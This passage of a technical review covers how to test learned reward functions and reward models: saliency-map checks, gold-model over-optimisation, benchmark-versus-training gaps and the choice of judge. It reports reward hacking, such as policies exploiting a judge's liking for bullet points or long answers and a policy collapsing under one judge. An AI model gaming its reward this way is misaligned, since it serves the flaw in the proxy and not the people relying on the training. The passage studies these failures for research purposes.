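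Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards in a version of the hungry-and-thirsty grid world that Booth and colleagues used. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a similar benefit when practitioners tuned eight reward weights. This is good evidence that the coefficient helps with hand-written rewards that have a few adjustable numbers. A neural network can agree with every ranked trajectory and still misjudge trajectories that weren't ranked. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards for feeding and scratching robots went wrong even though they predicted preferences very accurately.

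A reward function that predicts preferences better doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward functions with markedly different predictive accuracy produced policies of similar quality across 12 tasks. Those policies learned from recorded data without exploring, which may have kept them away from states where the rewards differed most.

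*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient because training policies would take too many resources. Its stated aim is a reward that ranks behaviour correctly, which is different from showing that the reward can train an agent.

### Looking at what the network responds to

A ranking shows that a reward is wrong but not why. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, to look for the reason. They then tested their guesses on invented inputs.

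In one small grid world, a goal appears in the top left or bottom right corner with equal probability, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it. The researchers trained a network to predict the true reward for each of an expert's steps from pictures taken before and after the step. Its predictions closely matched the true reward. To calculate the reward correctly, the network should find the goal in the first picture and check whether the agent covers it in the second. But the saliency map showed that the network used almost nothing from the first picture.

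They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so the network could output 1 whenever no goal was visible. They confirmed this with made-up images. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them, and strongly negative when there were many goals.

Michaud and colleagues then put goals in both corners permanently. The network now wrongly gave a reward of about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. New agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned the most reward. The flaw would matter if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would go for that object instead.

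The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers hid the score. With the score hidden, new agents trained on the network's output earned 540 points, 58% of what agents trained on the true reward earned. With the score visible, they earned 712 points, or 41%. Inspection revealed a real dependence in both cases, but not whether it would harm a new agent.

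### A working order

1. Score recorded behaviour that ranges from a beginner's to an expert's, from the same starting states, and compare the order with a person's. If the reward puts plainly bad behaviour above the best example, repair it before training anything.
2. Use saliency maps and invented inputs to look for shortcuts. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) adds eight sanity checks that don't depend on the learning algorithm. A shortcut that could matter in the planned use should become a case in the retraining test, and isn't enough to reject the reward.
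3. Where the true reward is known, measure the distance on a mixture of random, half-trained and expert behaviour. Use DARD or STARC if the dynamics will stay the same and the true reward covers the necessary steps, and treat EPIC with caution for neural networks. Measure a shaped copy of the true reward and a random reward too, and set aside any candidate that is no closer than the random one.
4. Train new agents on the rewards that remain.

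The last step, training a new agent, can't be skipped if the claim is that a new agent can learn from the reward. Distances that ignore shaping give the same score to a reward that guides an untrained agent and one that gives it no guidance. Retraining also provides the only direct evidence about what a stronger algorithm or a longer run will find, since a static score covers only the steps somebody thought to include. Skalse and colleagues leave settings with several agents to future work, so a poker reward still needs the matches against other players.

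## Running the test on reward models for language models

Developers use reward models to score a language model's answers. To test a reward model, researchers freeze it, train a language model (the policy) on its scores, and have an independent judge rate the policy's answers. Each policy starts from the same existing language model.

Best-of-N is a version of the test that takes less compute and involves no training. The policy writes N answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the judge rates only the highest-scoring answer.

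No formula gives the true reward for a comforting message to a friend, so a person, another language model or a second reward model may judge it instead. A program can check code and responses to some kinds of instructions.

Many recent reward models are generative language models that read two answers, write a critique and then name the better one. Most training algorithms need a score for each answer, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, ran a double-elimination tournament among the answers to each prompt and turned the results into scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't need scores, because it updates the policy from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

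### Gold reward models and over-optimisation

To get something like a known true reward, researchers often appoint a large reward model as the "gold" standard. The usual procedure is:

1. Have the gold model label pairs of answers.
2. Fit a smaller reward model to those labels.
3. Train a policy on the smaller model.
4. Score the policy's answers with the gold model at regular intervals.

Gold labels cost little, so researchers can follow training from start to finish, which would be expensive with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this arrangement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As they optimised harder against the smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

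Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found the same pattern in creative writing. They trained a gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. On other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then trained smaller judges on the gold model's labels. Some judges chose a story immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

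The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did at every size. But policies trained with the immediate judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons, and in five of the eight the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained with the 250-step version was better.

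The policy's score also depends heavily on when researchers measure it. With one trained reasoning judge, the policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would rate the peak version's stories above the final version's about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had a lower peak but ended higher, at 542, so whether training the judge helped depends on whether one compares peak or final scores.

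As in other retraining tests, the score after a number of steps fixed in advance is the fairer result, because the best stopping point for one policy may not suit another. Under the same reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at around step 320. That fits the idea that stronger learners find a reward's faults sooner, although Raychev and colleagues say their data don't establish the cause.

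A gold model is also a learned reward and has its own faults. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an immediate judge's best policy began with the same line, yet the gold model still rated them highly. When the team had a larger language model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose those from the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The gold model also gave its choice immediately, so it may have shared some preferences with the immediate judges.

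There is therefore little evidence that human readers would prefer the immediate judges' policies. There is better evidence that accuracy and teaching ability can diverge, because the team measured both against the same gold model. Part of that divergence could still come from the gold model, since its preferences may become odd on stories unlike the human-written ones it learned from.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

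Accuracy on pairs measures how often a reward model ranks two answers in the right order, but it doesn't measure how far apart their scores are. Razin and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that training can be extremely slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if it ranks those answers perfectly.

Suppose a policy tends to write three answers, and one reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the correct order. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which swaps the best two. The second is less accurate, but training on it moves the policy away from the worst answer much faster. Algorithms such as GRPO, which divide by the spread of scores within each group of answers, should remove part of the first model's disadvantage. Best-of-N isn't affected by the spread, since it uses only the order.

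An error can even make a reward model a better teacher. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. In its simplest version, each answer y has an underlying number, its logit, which determines how likely the policy is to write it. Training changes the logit at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward, and V the policy's average reward. A common answer of middling quality can therefore gain ground much faster than a rare excellent one.

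Suppose the policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 half the time, an excellent answer worth 1 one time in a hundred, and answers worth 0 otherwise. The average reward, V, is 0.26. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. The excellent answer's logit therefore rises about 16 times more slowly. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, V drops to 0.01, the mediocre answer's logit falls, and the excellent answer's rises slightly faster.

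Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre answers can delay training for arbitrarily long, so a reward error that steers the policy away from them can help. Other errors barely matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never writes. They also show that partial credit for partly correct answers can do harm if the starting policy writes such answers much more often than fully correct ones.

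Whether an error matters depends on the policy, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to predict how well a reward model will work for training. The team developed versions of accuracy that weight each error by its expected harm. These usually predicted the performance of trained policies better than plain accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

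### How well benchmark scores predict trained policies

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE; Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to check such scores against trained policies. It trained the policies with DPO on a fixed set of answers, so they had little chance to exploit a reward model with new answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses harder prompts, each with one good answer and three worse ones. According to the summary in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-N performance but often failed to predict how well policies performed after reinforcement learning.

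Lai and colleagues compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that were almost tied on three benchmarks, with 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, for instance. They used each judge to train a policy from Qwen3-8B with the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

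They suspected that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a reply for its bullet points when its real merit is sympathy. A policy can then raise its reward by adding bullet points. To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched it. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B's explanation failed to match in 36.7% of the cases where it chose correctly, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

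They then correlated two scores with the average performance of the trained policies. Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the right answer, and the stricter score also requires a matching explanation. The correlations cover only seven judges, and RRM-32B has a large effect on them. The rows without it are recalculated from the published scores of the other six:

| Score | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
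|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, seven judges | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Label and explanation, seven judges | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Label and explanation, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Label accuracy predicts the other six policies fairly well, so most of its apparent weakness comes from one failed judge. That failure still matters in practice because people consult a benchmark mainly to avoid such judges, and the stricter score gave warning of this one while label accuracy did not.

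With seven judges, the 95% interval for the HelpSteer3 correlation runs from about 0.68 to 0.99 for the stricter score and from −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy. Six of the seven judges are trained or untrained versions of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Agreement on reasons is therefore a promising predictor, but it needs testing on many more unrelated judges. Measuring that agreement also depends on Gemini's explanations being right.

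Preferences that differ between people are harder to benchmark. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good answers in which only one meets a particular user's wishes. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, then by the results of using them for best-of-16 selection and PPO training. The rank correlation with accuracy was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised benchmarks, the correlations were both 0.09 for best-of-16, and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

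These are improvements, but the correlations remain low. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the 5% level. Ma and colleagues argue that their rankings are reliable because they measured each model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area. More pairs make each accuracy more precise, but the correlation is still computed from only six reward models.

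### Best-of-N and training can disagree

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models that handle disagreement between human annotators differently. One learned the share of annotators who preferred each answer, another learned only the majority's choice, and a third predicted both an average reward and its uncertainty. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the gold standard was UltraRM-13b, an open reward model.

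In best-of-N, the three reward models led to similar gold scores on 500 prompts. When Fang and colleagues trained policies with PPO, those trained on the majority-vote model and the uncertainty model quickly got worse. Choosing by RewardBench score would have been a mistake, because the two models that failed scored 75.9% and 73.2%, while the one trained on annotators' shares scored 71.7%. That model scored highest of the three on PPE's human preferences, at 59.3%.

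Best-of-N can miss such faults because it makes an answer at most N times as likely as before. An answer that the policy writes once in a million attempts comes up at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16, so the judge will almost never see it, even if the reward model greatly overrates it. Training has no such limit, since each update can make a highly rewarded answer more common until the policy writes little else.

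Wang and colleagues also got different results from the two methods. They trained one judge to match both human critiques and human choices, and another to match choices alone. On Arena-Hard v2.0, a set of difficult user requests, the choices-only judge did slightly better in best-of-2 (3.69% against 3.56%) and best-of-4 (3.93% against 3.85%), while the critique-trained judge did better in best-of-8 (4.64% against 4.30%). After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the critique-trained judge did clearly better than the one trained with the choices-only judge. The small best-of-N gaps may be due to chance, but a team relying on best-of-2 or best-of-4 would have had no reason to prefer the judge that produced the better policy.

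Best-of-N can still expose a bad reward model with little compute. On the programming test HumanEval+, the policy solved 77.1% of problems without selection. Picking the best of eight answers with the choices-only judge lowered this to 75.0%, while the critique-trained judge raised it to 86.0%. A reward model that makes results worse in best-of-N is a poor candidate for training, but one that improves them still needs to be tested with a training run.

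### Changing only the reward model

Researchers can attribute a difference between policies to the reward model only if they keep everything else the same. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnGRICH*. They trained four generative judges from Gemma3-12B. One learned only from people's choices, and the other three also used human critiques in different ways. They then used each judge to train a policy from the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for 100 steps of GRPO on HelpSteer3 prompts.

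IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer follows its instructions, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 use a language model as judge. All figures are percentages:

| Policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Judge trained on choices only | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| RC-GRPO judge | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
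| RM-NLHF judge | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH judge | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

The policy trained with the EnGRICH judge scored highest on all three tests. In this case, the best judge for training was also the most accurate, averaging 70.3% across seven benchmarks while the others scored between 66.6% and 67.4%. IFEval is useful evidence because it measures instruction following without a language model as judge. The policies trained with the other three judges got slightly worse on IFEval, even as their Arena-Hard scores rose.

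Chance could still affect the results. Judging from the percentages, IFEval contains 541 prompts, so the EnGRICH policy passed only 12 more than the starting model. Li and colleagues report one result for each judge and no spread between training runs. A hundred steps may also be too few to reveal over-optimisation. The policy's prompts came from HelpSteer3, which had also supplied the human critiques, so prompts from another source would test the judges harder.

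An untrained judge would make a good control. Lai and colleagues included one, using Qwen3-8B to judge a policy that also started from Qwen3-8B. The policy's average score over eight tests rose from 53.9 to 58.1. With the judge trained only to pick the right answer, the policy reached 57.6, and with the judge also trained on explanations, it reached 59.7. Most of the gain therefore required no reward learning. A random reward would be a stricter control, particularly with Qwen policies, since some of them improve at maths even when rewarded at random.

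### The answers a policy has to beat

Many tests report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a stored comparison answer. The win rate depends on who wrote the comparison answers, much as a win rate in a game depends on the opponent.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, still measured Arena-Hard wins against GPT-4-0314, a model from March 2023. They used DPO to train policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different reward models, including their own, STEP-GRM. These are some of their results:

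| Model | Wins against GPT-4-0314 | AlpacaEval wins | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | 50.0% | 22.1% | 35.3% |
| Starting model | 51.3% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Trained with Skywork | 55.1% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Trained with STEP-GRM (8B) | 56.6% | 47.7% | 42.1% |

The starting model already beat GPT-4-0314 slightly more often than not, so GPT-4-0314 is a fairly even match for this small policy. That makes it a much more useful opponent than a random player in poker, because win rates distinguish policies best when the two sides are close. But a 56.6% win rate is almost no evidence of how the policy compares with current models, and a stronger policy might win nearly every comparison whichever reward model it was trained on.

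The margin between reward models is also small. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 55% has a standard error of about 2 points, more than the 1.5 points between STEP-GRM and Skywork. It would be more informative to have both policies answer the same prompts and have the judge choose between their answers. A policy that beats the old model more often may still lose to the other policy, because preferences between answers can be circular.

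Chen and colleagues also trained their policies offline, on a fixed set of answers that the reward model had ranked. The reward model never scored the answers that the policy would have written as it changed, so the policy had little opportunity to find the reward model's weaknesses. Their result supports using STEP-GRM to rank data for DPO, but it does not show that STEP-GRM can safely supervise a long run of reinforcement learning.

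### Choosing the judge

When Wang and colleagues compared their two trained policies directly, they used four language models as judges. The policy trained with the critique-trained judge won more often under all four, but by very different margins:

| Judge | Wins | Losses | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.7% | 34.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.0% | 37.7% | 17.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 41.6% | 5.6 |
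| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 49.5% | 44.0% | 5.5 |

The direction of the result looks fairly secure, but the size of the lead depends mostly on the judge. The average lead of 12.9 points is therefore hard to interpret, because other judges would give a different average. With fewer than a thousand prompts, a lead of 5 or 6 points is less than two standard errors, so results from Kimi or Qwen alone could not have supported a firm conclusion.

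Language-model judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and policies learn to write them if the reward model has the same bias. On AlpacaEval, training with STEP-GRM raised the raw win rate by 14.2 points but the length-adjusted rate by only 5.9. In the direct comparison by Wang and colleagues, the winning policy wrote shorter answers than the other, so a preference for length can't explain its lead.

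Researchers should avoid a judge from the same family as the reward model, or one that supplied its training labels, because the two may make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Max to prepare training material for EnGRICH and a different model, GPT-5.5, to judge the Arena-Hard answers.

It also helps to check the judge against human ratings, on answers as close in quality as those it will compare. Ma and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of pairs, but those pairs were chosen to be easy to tell apart. On a five-point scale for meeting the user's wishes, people rated the preferred answers about 4.9 on average and the rejected ones about 1.5. Answers from two policies trained from the same model will usually differ much less, so the judge may make more mistakes on them.

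### Policies from another family

A reward model built on one family of language models can be used to train a policy from another. The EnGRICH judge, a Gemma model, improved a Qwen policy on all three tests. Sharing a family doesn't guarantee success, since RRM-32B is built on a Qwen model and the Qwen policy trained with it collapsed.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect some reward models to suit one policy better than another. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, in which case the second policy would learn slowly. In the analysis by Shang and colleagues, an error in the reward model does little harm if the policy rarely writes the affected answer, but may do a lot if it writes that answer often.

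None of these experiments isolates the effect of model family. A suitable test would take one reward model and one starting policy from each of two families, then train each policy with each reward model, using the same prompts and number of steps. If each reward model gave better results with the policy from its own family, compatibility would matter. If one reward model gave better results with both policies, its quality would matter more. Until someone runs this test on the models in question, a laboratory that changes the policy's family should repeat the retraining test with the new policy.
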